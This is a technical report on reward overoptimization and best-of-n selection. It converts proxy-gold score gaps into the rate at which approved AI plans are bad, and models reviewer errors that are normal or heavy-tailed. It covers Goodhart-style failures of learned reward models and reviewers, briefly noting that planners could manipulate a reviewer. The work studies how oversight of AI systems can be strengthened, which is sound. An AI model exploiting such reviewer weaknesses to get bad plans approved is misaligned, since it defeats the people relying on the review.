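# From reward overoptimization to approval errors: how often an approved plan is bad as search widens

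## Score gaps, approval errors and the quantities to keep apart

Reward overoptimization happens when someone selects too hard on an imperfect measure of quality. The measured quality keeps rising while the real quality lags behind and, past some point, may fall. Researchers have studied it mainly in language models, where a second model, the reward model, scores candidate answers in place of a human judge. They usually report the average score of the chosen answers and their average real quality. A person who has to approve an AI system's plans instead needs to know the probability that the plan about to go ahead is bad. The averages alone aren't enough to compute that probability, and the literature makes the job harder by using one name for several error rates.

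### The setting

The planner is the system that generates candidate plans. It might be a language model writing a patch for a faulty program or an agent proposing how to spend a budget. It generates n plans for each task, where n is the search width. A reviewer, which may be a person, another model or a suite of automatic tests, gives each plan a score S. If a test suite can only pass or fail a plan, the scores are 1 and 0. The reviewer approves every plan that scores at least t, the approval threshold, and somebody then carries out one of the approved plans.

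The true value V of a plan is how good it really is, on a continuous scale. Papers on reward models call V the gold score and S the proxy score. A plan is bad if V is below a stated cutoff c, the lowest value that the people who live with the outcome would accept. No one can observe at the time of approval whether a plan meets this cutoff. The cutoff is easy to confuse with the threshold, which applies to the reviewer's estimate and which the reviewer can move at will.

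The selection rule determines which plan goes forward. First-approved selection takes the first plan that passes, or a random one of those that pass. Top-score selection, called best-of-n in the machine-learning literature, takes the candidate with the highest score. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) similarly distinguish ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. A planner may also choose among the approved plans by its own criterion.

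### Overoptimization and the mean gap

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use "overoptimization" to mean optimizing against a learned score so much that it eventually hurts the true objective. They treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A plan can earn a high score because it is good or because the reviewer has erred in its favour. Selecting for high scores selects for both, so the winner's score rises faster than its value as the search widens.

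*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with probability 49%, and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with probability 2%, and has an acceptability of 0.4. The score mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature and is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary samples, but the worst output has the highest score. Suppose a planner draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. With one draw, the average score is 0.55 and the average acceptability is 0.74 (own arithmetic, here and below). With ten draws, both rise, to 0.62 and 0.81. With a hundred draws, the average score rises to 0.64 but the average acceptability falls to 0.47, because the planner keeps the rare output whenever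 it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it at least once is now 87%.

The mean proxy–gold gap is the average of S − V over the selected outputs. In the example it goes from −0.19 at one draw to +0.17 at a hundred. Only the change is informative, because the score and the acceptability do not share a zero point. Gao and colleagues, who describe the gap as "the shortfall between predicted and actual reward", avoided this problem by recentring every reward model so that the starting model's average output scores 0. They plotted their averages against the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from the original one. Later theory has added other measures. *Whether or Where?* (2026) lists distribution shift, coverage and bounds on win rates among the approaches to best-of-n, but these, like the gap and the KL divergence, are different quantities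 from the probability that an approved plan is bad.

### From two error rates to the bad share

Let p be the probability that a plan generated by the planner is good (V ≥ c). Two rates describe the reviewer's behaviour at a given threshold. The true-positive rate τ is the probability that a good plan passes, and the false-positive rate f is the probability that a bad plan passes.

Take one plan at random. It is good and passes with probability τp. It is bad and passes with probability f(1−p). There is no other way to pass, so the reviewer approves a share τp + f(1−p) of all plans, and Bayes' rule gives the bad share among approvals as the bad part of that sum divided by the whole:

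bad share among approvals = f(1−p) / (τp + f(1−p))

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same identity in *ROC-n-reroll* for the good share, which is one minus the bad share. They use different letters, with π for the share of correct answers and τ for the threshold.

Suppose 90% of a planner's plans are good, and a reviewer approves 80% of the good plans and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the reviewer approves 720 of the 900 good ones and 5 of the 100 bad ones. So 5 of the 725 approved plans are bad, or about 0.7% (own arithmetic). The reviewer's false-positive rate, which is the share of bad plans that get approved, is 5%, about seven times as high.

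The formula is easier to use in odds. Before review, the odds of a bad plan are 1 to 9. Approval multiplies them by f/τ, here 1/16, which gives 1 to 144. The factor of 16 describes the reviewer at this threshold, but the bad share among approved plans depends just as much on how often the planner's plans are good. If half were good, 5.9% of the plans approved by the same reviewer, with its 5% false-positive rate, would be bad. If one in ten were good, the bad share would be 36% (own arithmetic). When τ and f are equal, the verdict carries no information, and the bad share stays at its pre-review value of 1−p.

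Two more probabilities matter when n is larger than one. The first is the probability that at least one bad plan in the batch passes, which is 1 − (1 − f(1−p))ⁿ if the plans are independent draws from the same source. The second is the selected-plan error, the probability that the plan that goes forward is bad, given that the reviewer approved it. At n = 1, the selected-plan error equals the bad share among approvals.

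| Quantity | Meaning | The reviewer above, n = 1 (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy–gold gap | average of S − V over the selected plans | not computable from p, τ and f |
| False-positive rate | how often a bad plan passes | 5% |
| Bad share among approvals | how often a plan that passed is bad | 0.7% |
| At least one bad plan passes | chance of a bad approval anywhere in the batch | 0.5% |
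| Selected-plan error | how often the approved plan that goes forward is bad | 0.7% |

The words "given that the reviewer approved it" matter because some systems produce an output even when nothing passes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses such a system and sums two terms, one for batches with at least one approval and one for batches with none. The difference is large for the reviewer above, which rejects 275 plans in 1,000, 95 of them bad. If a planner has only one plan and goes ahead with it even after a rejection, the plan is bad 10% of the time, the same as with no review (own arithmetic).

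### One name for two rates

Dorner and colleagues use "false positive rate" for f, the usual sense in statistics. Others use it for the bad share among approvals. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, divided by the number of solutions that the automatic check marked correct, and so approved.

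Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use "false positive rate" in both senses. Their formal set-up defines a conditional false positive rate, the probability that a wrong solution passes the checker. But their table headed "False-Positive Rates" gives the share of passing solutions that human experts found wrong: 28% on problems where two attempts were enough to obtain a passing solution, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. In that last group, the probability that a wrong solution passes, f, could be far below 49%. If one in ten solutions were right and every right solution passed, an f of about 11% would produce a bad share of 49% (own arithmetic).

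Stroebl and colleagues used unit tests to check programs. They plot a "false positive rate" that rises with the number of attempts, but the model in their appendix fixes the chance that a wrong program passes at 25%. The plotted rate is presumably the share of passing programs that are wrong.

An experiment in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) shows how far these numbers can diverge on real counts. A small language model continued film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true value, and a trained reward model picked the highest-scoring of 32 continuations. A continuation was acceptable if its true value was above zero, and approved if its reward-model score was above zero. Of the winners, 1,539 were acceptable and approved, 210 unacceptable and approved, 177 unacceptable and rejected, and 74 acceptable and rejected. The 210 approval errors are 54% of unacceptable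 winners (the false-positive rate), 12% of approved winners, and 10.5% of all winners (own arithmetic). Rho and Lee describe the false-positive rate as "the frequency at which misaligned responses are shown to the user", which fits the 10.5% better than the 54%. Their counts add up to 2,000 although they report 1,000 prompts, so the percentages are safer to use than the totals.

### Why an average fixes no error rate

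Suppose the plans that go forward have an average score of 2 and an average true value of 1, so the gap is 1. A plan is bad if its true value is below 0. If the true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of the plans are bad. If the standard deviation is 2, about 31% are bad (own arithmetic), even though the average score, the average true value and the gap are the same.

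The gap and the error rate can move in opposite directions. If a wider search in the population with the standard deviation of 0.5 raises the average score from 2 to 4 and the average true value from 1 to 1.5, the gap grows from 1 to 2.5, but the share of bad plans falls from about 2% to about 0.1% (own arithmetic). A widening gap shows that the reviewer's scores have become less trustworthy as predictions, but the plans themselves can still be getting better.

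Rho and Lee's results also show that the mean true value and the number of approval errors can move separately. As they widened the search from 1 to 32 continuations, the mean true value improved, but the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model approved rose from 104 to 210. They then tried a guardrail that raises the threshold as the number of samples grows. The mean true value hardly changed, at 0.466 against 0.486, while false approvals fell from 210 to 63. Some of that 70% fall comes from approving less, since the guardrail let through 1,116 winners, compared with 1,749 under plain top-score selection. The bad share among approvals fell by about half, from 12% to just under 6%. Similarly, some of the earlier rise from 104 to 210 may come from approving more, since a wider search finds something to approve on more prompts. The results cover only one sentiment task with a 270-million-parameter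 model, and a classifier stood in for human judgement, so they don't show how often the mean and the error count move separately.

A mean does limit the error rate if the scale has a known maximum. Suppose true values lie between 0 and 1 with mean m, and a plan is bad if its value is below a cutoff c. Every bad plan then falls short of 1 by more than 1−c, while the average shortfall is 1−m, so the share of bad plans cannot exceed (1−m)/(1−c). With a mean of 0.9 and a cutoff of 0.5, the limit is 20% (own arithmetic). This bound is loose, and it doesn't apply to reward-model scores without a known maximum.

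### What a conversion needs

Taylor and Russell (1939) solved a version of this problem in industrial psychology. They calculated what proportion of the people an employer hires on a test score will succeed. The calculation takes three inputs: the base rate (the share of all applicants who would succeed), the selection ratio (the share the employer accepts) and the validity (the correlation between test score and later performance). *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the formula, which assumes that score and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution. The formula divides the probability that both lie above their cut points by the probability that the score does. A function in the R Project's package archive computes any one of the four quantities (the three inputs and the proportion who succeed) from the other three.

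If half the applicants are able to succeed, the validity is 0.50 and only the best tenth are hired, 84% of those hired succeed. In this report's terms, 16% of approvals are bad, but the false-positive rate is only 3.2% because the employer rejects nearly all applicants, including good ones (own arithmetic). In Rho and Lee's counts, the false-positive rate was much larger than the share of approvals that were bad, so neither rate can be used in place of the other, even as a rough upper bound.

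The Taylor–Russell method works because its inputs and assumptions, between them, settle four things. A conversion from scores to approval errors needs all of them:

- The cutoff on true value. In the three-output example a cutoff of 0.5 makes 2% of the outputs bad and a cutoff of 0.7 makes 51% of them bad (own arithmetic). Reward models trained on comparisons contain no such line. As Rho and Lee point out, comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant, so the winner may be merely the least bad of a poor batch. Their remedy was to let the (simulated) annotators reject every candidate, which ties a score of zero to the point of indifference between accepting and rejecting. The zero in Gao and colleagues' experiments marks the average output of the starting model, which may or may not be good enough for anyone's purpose.

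- The approval threshold on the score. Each threshold gives one pair of values for f and τ. The ROC curve plots τ against f for all of them, and a reviewer works at one point of that curve at a time.

- The joint distribution of score and true value among the plans this planner generates for this kind of task. At a fixed cutoff and threshold, p, τ and f summarise it well enough for the Bayes formula. The mean gap summarises it in a way that does not yield p, τ or f. A correlation is sufficient only with an assumption about the shape of the distribution, such as Taylor and Russell's normal one, and a few rare outputs with inflated scores are enough to break that assumption where it matters most, among the highest scores.

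- The selection rule. Taylor and Russell's employer hires everyone above the line, so the bad share among approvals is the whole answer. If only the top scorer goes forward, the answer depends on how many bad plans sit at the very top of the score range, and two reviewers with identical p, τ and f can differ there. If the planner picks among the approved plans by a goal of its own, one also has to know how that goal relates to true value among the plans that pass.

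## A reviewer whose errors are random noise

The simplest assumption is that the reviewer's score S is the plan's true value V plus random noise X, so S = V + X. The error X is independent of V, so a plan's quality doesn't affect the size or direction of the reviewer's mistake. A panel that is a little generous on some days and a little harsh on others roughly fits this model, but a panel that overrates long, confident plans doesn't fit it if bad plans are more often long and confident. Gao and colleagues use the model to describe regressional Goodhart, the part of Goodhart's law that comes from noise alone.

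### Estimating a plan's value from its score

Suppose that V and X both follow normal distributions and that the error averages zero. Let μ be the average true value of the planner's plans. Someone who sees only the score s should then expect a true value of

E[V | S = s] = μ + k(s − μ), where k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately when V is normal and the errors are small and bounded, whatever their distribution. The factor k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between plans. If a plan scores one point above the mean, then on average k of that point reflects the plan's real value and the rest is random error.

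Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, considers a government programme that tests two thousand health interventions in randomised trials. If the quality of the interventions and the noise in the trials both have a standard deviation of 1, k is one half, and an intervention that performs at 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, k is one tenth, and an intervention that performs at 10, about the best result in the programme, has an expected quality of 1. That is better than 84% of interventions but not exceptional.

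An error rate also requires the spread around this expectation. Among plans with the same score, true values are normally distributed with variance k·Var(X), whatever the score. The probability that a plan with score s falls below the cutoff c is therefore

P(V < c | S = s) = Φ( (c − μ − k(s − μ)) / √(k·Var(X)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. As the score rises, the expected value moves up and the spread stays the same. A higher score always means a lower chance that the plan is bad.

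### A widening gap with a falling error rate

Let V and X both be standard normal, and let a plan be bad if its true value is below 0. Then half of all plans are bad, k is one half, and the formula reduces to Φ(−s/√2). The scores have variance 2, so the share of plans that score above s is also Φ(−s/√2). In this example, the chance that a plan with score s is bad equals the chance that a new plan from the same planner would outscore it.

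The chance that the top-scoring of n plans is bad therefore equals the chance that one more plan would outscore it. Each of the n + 1 plans is equally likely to have the highest score, so both chances are exactly 1/(n+1) (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of this subsection).

The gap S − V is the error X, which averages s/2 among plans with score s, so the winner's expected gap is half its expected score. The highest of n standard normal draws averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. To get the gaps in the table, we multiply these averages by √2, the standard deviation of the scores, and halve the results.

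| Plans searched (n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average gap | Winner is bad | First approved plan is bad (threshold 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 9.1% | 25% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.1% | 25% |

The reviewer overrates the highest-scoring of a thousand plans by more than two standard deviations of true value, yet only one such winner in 1,001 is bad. On average, half of a high score is random error and half is true value. As the search widens and the winning score rises, the reviewer therefore overrates the winner by more, but the winner's true value also rises, so it is less likely to be bad.

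The fifth column counts every winner, including those the reviewer would reject. If the reviewer approves only winners that score at least 0, the selected-plan error is 25% for a single plan and 9.0% at n = 10. The second figure is almost the same as without a threshold, because nearly every batch of ten contains a plan that passes.

The 25% in the last column follows from geometry. If V and X are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, because V and X are independent standard normal variables. The probability that it lands in a wedge with its tip at the origin is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. Approved plans, with V + X ≥ 0, fill half the plane, or 180 degrees. Bad approved plans, which also have V < 0, fill a 45-degree wedge, a quarter of that half.

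With first-approved selection, the plan that goes forward is a random draw from the approved half, however many attempts the planner needed. A wider search only lowers the chance that no plan is approved, which is 1 in 2ⁿ for n plans. The average gap also stays at 0.56.

The chance that the top pick is bad is exactly 1/(n+1) only because value and error have equal spreads. With Neyman's noisier trials, where the error has a standard deviation of 3, that chance falls slowly, from 31% at n = 10 to 20% at n = 100 and 14% at n = 1,000. The average gap grows over the same range from 4.4 to 7.1 and then 9.2.

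El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same model but measure the correlation between score and true value among the plans that survive selection. They prove that with normal errors this correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. In the example with equal spreads, the correlation falls from 0.71 among all plans to 0.30 among the top 1%, so the reviewer has trouble ranking these top plans. But the share of bad plans also falls, from 50% to 0.5%.

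### Errors with heavy tails

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The reassuring results above don't hold for heavy-tailed errors, because a very high score then carries little information about value.

*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) gives the example of testing a new web page. A 2% improvement, give or take 1%, is persuasive, but a 50% improvement with the same margin probably means that somebody set up the test wrongly. The same reasoning applies when a plan scores far above anything the reviewer has given before. If exceptional errors are much more common than exceptional plans, a huge error is the better explanation, and a score explained by a huge error is no reason to think the plan is better than average.

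Cunningham traces the idea to a 1961 paper by the statistician Bruno de Finetti on the rejection of outliers. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review later proofs that heavy-tailed models disregard a source of information that conflicts strongly enough with the others.

A small example shows how much the tail matters. Half of a planner's plans are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of −1. A good plan needs an error of s − 1 to reach the score s, and a bad plan needs an error of s + 1. If g is the density of the error, Bayes' rule gives

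P(bad | S = s) = g(s+1) / (g(s+1) + g(s−1))

The table compares three error distributions: the standard normal, the Laplace with scale 1 (whose tail shrinks exponentially) and Student's t with three degrees of freedom (whose tail shrinks only like 1/x³).

| Score | Bad, normal error | Bad, Laplace error | Bad, Student's t error (own arithmetic throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
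| 1 | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 12% | 19% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 12% | 31% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 12% | 48% |

With Student's t errors, a score of 2 is the most reassuring a plan can get, and every point above that makes the plan more suspect. *Whether or Where?* proves that the three columns follow a general pattern for true values with an upper limit. As the score rises, the expected true value approaches its maximum under normal errors, settles at a plateau under Laplace errors and returns to the planner's average under heavy-tailed errors.

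With Student's t errors, the error rate of top-score selection falls at first and then climbs. The top pick is bad 50% of the time at n = 1, about 14% at n = 10, 22% at n = 100, 34% at n = 1,000 and 48% at a million (own arithmetic). Between 100 and 1,000 plans, the average gap grows from about 6 to about 14 as the error rate rises. Under normal errors, the gap also widens, but the error rate falls. First-approved selection with a threshold of 0 gives a bad share of 20% at every n (own arithmetic), so by n = 100 the highest-scoring plan is slightly more likely to be bad than a random plan that passed.

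Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for plans that score at least t. They assume that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean, X is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's. As t goes to infinity, the average true value of the plans that pass approaches the average for all plans, a result they call catastrophic Goodhart. They note that this set-up could model an agent that takes random acceptable actions, which is first-approved selection with a very high threshold.

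Their theorem concerns the average, but the same reasoning applies to the bad share. In the example with values of 1 and −1, if the threshold is 1,000, a good plan needs an error of at least 999 to pass and a bad plan needs at least 1,001. Under a 1/x³ tail, the second probability is 99.4% of the first (own arithmetic). The false-positive and true-positive rates therefore become almost equal, and the bad share of approvals approaches the base rate, 1 − p. When true values have no upper limit, a few plans may pass because their true value is very high, but the condition on the tail of V makes them too rare to matter. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of approved plans grows without limit.

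The winning plan's average true value can keep rising until the search is very wide, and only then start to fall. In simulations of top-score selection with up to 512 plans, *Whether or Where?* found that this average rose and then fell for Student's t errors with up to six degrees of freedom, at all six levels of correlation between score and value. A higher correlation made the fall later and smaller but did not prevent it. With thirty degrees of freedom, the average was still rising at 512 plans, although in theory it must eventually fall. The winner of n plans depends almost entirely on the top 1/n of the score distribution, so results from a trial with a few hundred plans may not hold for a search through a hundred thousand.

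A reviewer who takes more care over some plans than others can have a similar effect, even without making any single wild judgement. Neyman supposes that half of the trials have noise of 1 and half have noise of 3, and that nobody knows which. A high result then suggests that the trial was noisy, so expected quality falls over a middle range of results before rising again. The chance that an intervention is worse than average is 25% at a result of 2, 31% at 4 and 15% at 10 (own arithmetic). When Neyman lets the noise level vary more widely, following a log-normal distribution, expected quality no longer recovers. It peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, and is lower for any higher result.

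El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can be when the reviewer's errors are thick-tailed. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value, selecting a smaller fraction of plans than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 allows selection of about the top half, 0.99 the top 14%, and 0.99995 the top 1%. Since the best of n plans comes roughly from the top 1/n, these fractions correspond to searches of about 2, 7 and 100 plans (own arithmetic). The limit looks too strict for someone who only wants to avoid bad plans. In the Student's t example, the correlation is 0.5, which would rule out any selection, yet taking the best of ten plans cuts the bad share from 50% to 14%.

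Rescaling the scores doesn't help either, because picking the top-scoring plan from a fixed batch uses only the order of the scores. If a reviewer compresses an unlimited scale to 0–10 and keeps the order, the gap may shrink to almost nothing, but the same plan still gets the top score and is just as likely to be bad. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function does prevent catastrophic Goodhart when developers train a model against it.

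The limited evidence on real reward models suggests that their errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for random token strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A direct search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores. These tests measured scores rather than errors, but heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too.

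If the errors were normal and independent of true quality, true quality should keep rising with the score, but Gao and colleagues measured a decline under heavy selection. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on true quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

### Independent noise never does worse than no review

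Returning to the base rate is as bad as it gets under independent errors, whatever their distribution. Take a plan with true value v. It passes if X ≥ t − v, which happens with probability

h(v) = P(X ≥ t − v)

A better plan can pass with a less favorable error, so the approval probability h(v) never falls as v rises. Every good plan (v ≥ c) therefore passes with probability at least h(c), and every bad plan (v < c) passes with probability at most h(c). Averaging within each group gives τ ≥ h(c) ≥ f. Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by f/τ, which is at most 1, so the share of bad plans among those approved is at most 1 − p. Under first-approved selection, this bound holds at every n.

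Under top-score selection, a plan goes forward if its score beats M, which is the highest score among its n − 1 rivals or the approval threshold, whichever is higher. The rivals are independent draws, so M works like any other threshold for this plan, and the argument above applies to every value M might take. A good plan therefore wins at least as often as a bad one, and the selected-plan error can't exceed 1 − p either. The error rate can still rise as the search widens. In the Student's t example it rises from 14% to 34%, but it can't exceed 50%, the error rate among that planner's unselected plans. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum post that preceded Kwa and colleagues' paper, proves the matching result that the average true value of the plans above a threshold is never lower than that of a random plan.

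If the reviewer's errors are heavy-tailed, widening the search can raise the error rate no higher than the share of the planner's plans that are bad. If 90% of its plans are good, that limit is 10%. If only one in a thousand is good, the limit is 99.9%, and almost every plan approved after a very wide search may be bad.

The proof requires the errors to have the same distribution for good and bad plans. If they favour bad plans, for instance because the scores of bad plans scatter more widely, f can exceed τ, making the approved plans worse than a random sample. Errors that average to zero at every level of quality aren't enough, since the same forum post gives an example of a reviewer with such errors whose highest-rated plans are worse than random.

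*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which the errors tend to be larger when the true value is lower. Hard selection then drives the true value towards zero, the lowest it can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected value can even fall without limit if the error's tail is thickest for the worst plans. So if the approved plans are worse than the planner's unselected ones by more than chance would explain, independent noise can't be the cause.

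## Best-of-n experiments with a learned reward model

Most research on reward overoptimization builds on the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who measured how the average true value of the chosen answer changes as a best-of-n search widens. These measurements take a very large number of labels, and human judges were too expensive. The experiments instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for its InstructGPT models. This model's scores are the gold scores. The reviewers were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the larger model's labels.

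### From comparisons to a curve

The planner was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. It generated pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the gold model always labelled the answer it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 such comparisons and held back a tenth to test the proxies. In the search, the planner generated n answers to an instruction, the proxy scored them, and the gold model then scored the answer with the highest proxy score. The average of these gold scores over many instructions gave one point on the curve for each n.

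The points fit a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here R(d) is the average gold score of the picked answers, on a scale where the planner's ordinary answers average 0 and gold scores have a variance of 1. The logarithm is natural, and d² is the KL divergence between the picked answers and the ordinary ones. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so if no two scores tie, this divergence can be calculated from n alone. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

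Gao and colleagues chose this form after looking at searches up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested its advance prediction for a search with n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies have a smaller β. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A planner with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than the smaller planner, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so the experiments give a law for the true value but not for the proxy–gold gap.

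They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the planner itself to earn high proxy scores. The gold score then follows a different form:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

By my calculation, this curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near the start of training. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. The divergence grows roughly with log n in best-of-n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

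Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A planner can change its wording in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. They also expect that the scaling laws may break down for planners that can actively manipulate the reviewer, which their GPT-3-series models could not do. The experiments do not cover the difference between what the gold model rewards and what people want.

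The gold score for a single question can change erratically as n grows, and the average curve is smooth because it combines many such paths. In one example from the paper, the question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer selected from 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

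### Assuming a spread

To turn the average gold score of the top pick into an error rate, someone has to set the cutoff c and assume how the picks' gold scores scatter around their average. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

top-pick error = Φ((c − R(d)) / σ)

The next table uses α = 1, β = 0.25 and a spread σ of 1 at every n, which are round numbers, not fitted values. Its error columns count every top pick because no approval threshold applies yet.

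| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average gold score | Error if bad means below −1 | Error if bad means below 0 (own arithmetic throughout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 | 3.3% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 4.8% | 25.4% |

With a constant spread, the error is lowest where the average is highest, at d = 2 or about 147 candidates. Searching further is overoptimizing, and both the average and the error get worse. But in this example, with a cutoff of −1, the error at n = 60,000 is still less than a third of the 15.9% without search. It returns to 15.9% only at d = α/β = 4, where the average gold score is back at 0. Reaching that point takes about 24 million candidates (own arithmetic), far outside the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

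This conclusion depends on the assumed spread. Rescaling the gold scores to a variance of 1 makes a spread of 1 a natural starting value at n = 1, but the curve doesn't show the spread at larger n. Selection could narrow it. In the model with independent normal noise and equal variances, the true values of the top picks have a standard deviation of about 0.75 at n = 1,000. With that spread and the average of 0.95 from the table, the error would be 0.5% rather than 2.5%. If the spread grew to 1.5, the error would be 9.6% (own arithmetic, here and in the rest of this subsection).

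The spread can easily grow if a wide search fools the reviewer on some tasks but not on others. Suppose that at n = 1,000 the picks average 1.4 on nine tasks in ten and −3 on the tenth, with a standard deviation of 0.7 within each group. The overall average is then 0.96, almost the same as in the table, but the spread is 1.5 and 10% of the picks are bad. If the spread was still 1 at n = 100, the error would have risen more than fourfold, from 2.3% to 10%. The average would have fallen by only 0.04, so a published curve of averages would look almost flat between these two points.

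Even an exact figure for the spread would leave the shape of the distribution open. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest error that is possible when only the mean m and the standard deviation σ are known, for a cutoff below the mean:

P(V ≤ c) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (m − c)²)

At n = 1,000, with a mean of 0.95, a spread of 1 and a cutoff of −1, the error rate can be at most about 21%. It reaches that limit if 21% of the picks score just below −1 and the other 79% score about 1.47. It can also be zero, for instance if half of the picks score −0.05 and half score 1.95. The 2.5% figure comes from assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

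The same limits apply at every n, and they don't determine whether the error rate rises or falls as n grows. With a spread of 1, the error rate could be anything up to 50% at n = 1 and anything up to 27% at n = 60,000. Widening the search from 1 to 60,000 candidates could therefore remove every bad pick or introduce the first ones, and both outcomes would fit the same averages and spread.

### Counting bad picks in a scored pool

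Nobody needs to assume a spread if the individual plans have gold scores. *Whether or Where?* proves that best-of-n depends on the reward model only through the average true value at each percentile of the score. If every bad plan counts as 1 and every good plan as 0, this average becomes b(u), the share of bad plans among those at percentile u. The top-pick error is then

∫₀¹ b(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the highest of n random percentiles. At n = 1 it gives every percentile the same weight, and at n = 1,000 it puts almost all the weight on the top 1%.

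In practice, an analyst has a finite pool of M plans, ranked from the lowest reviewer score to the highest. The plan at rank i is the top pick in a draw of n plans if it is drawn and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 plans below it. The probability of this is C(i−1, n−1) / C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top-pick error is the sum of these probabilities over the bad plans.

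Suppose a pool of five plans, in order of rising score, is bad, bad, good, good, bad. With one draw, the error is 60%. With two draws it falls to 50%, because the chance of picking one of the two lowest-scoring plans drops by more than the chance of picking the bad plan at the top rises. The error then rises to 60% with three draws, 80% with four and 100% with all five (own arithmetic). An analyst can calculate the error for every n up to the pool's size from one pool, without rerunning the search.

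Gao and colleagues used an unbiased estimator to compute average scores at every intermediate n from one large set of samples. If they had given each answer a 1 or a 0 instead of its gold score, the same samples would have produced an error curve.

With an approval threshold t, the selected-plan error is the sum of the winning chances of bad plans that score at least t, divided by the same sum for all plans that score at least t. With many tasks, both sums should run over all tasks before the division, because averaging the per-task ratios would give a task where the winner rarely passes the threshold the same weight as one where it nearly always does.

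### What a threshold costs in KL divergence

Suppose a reviewer can only approve or reject, approves a share a of the planner's plans, and the planner goes ahead with the first approved plan. The KL formula for best-of-n doesn't apply to this case. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, give the resulting distribution, in which rejected plans have probability zero and every approved plan is 1/a times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the plans that go forward, so it equals log(1/a).

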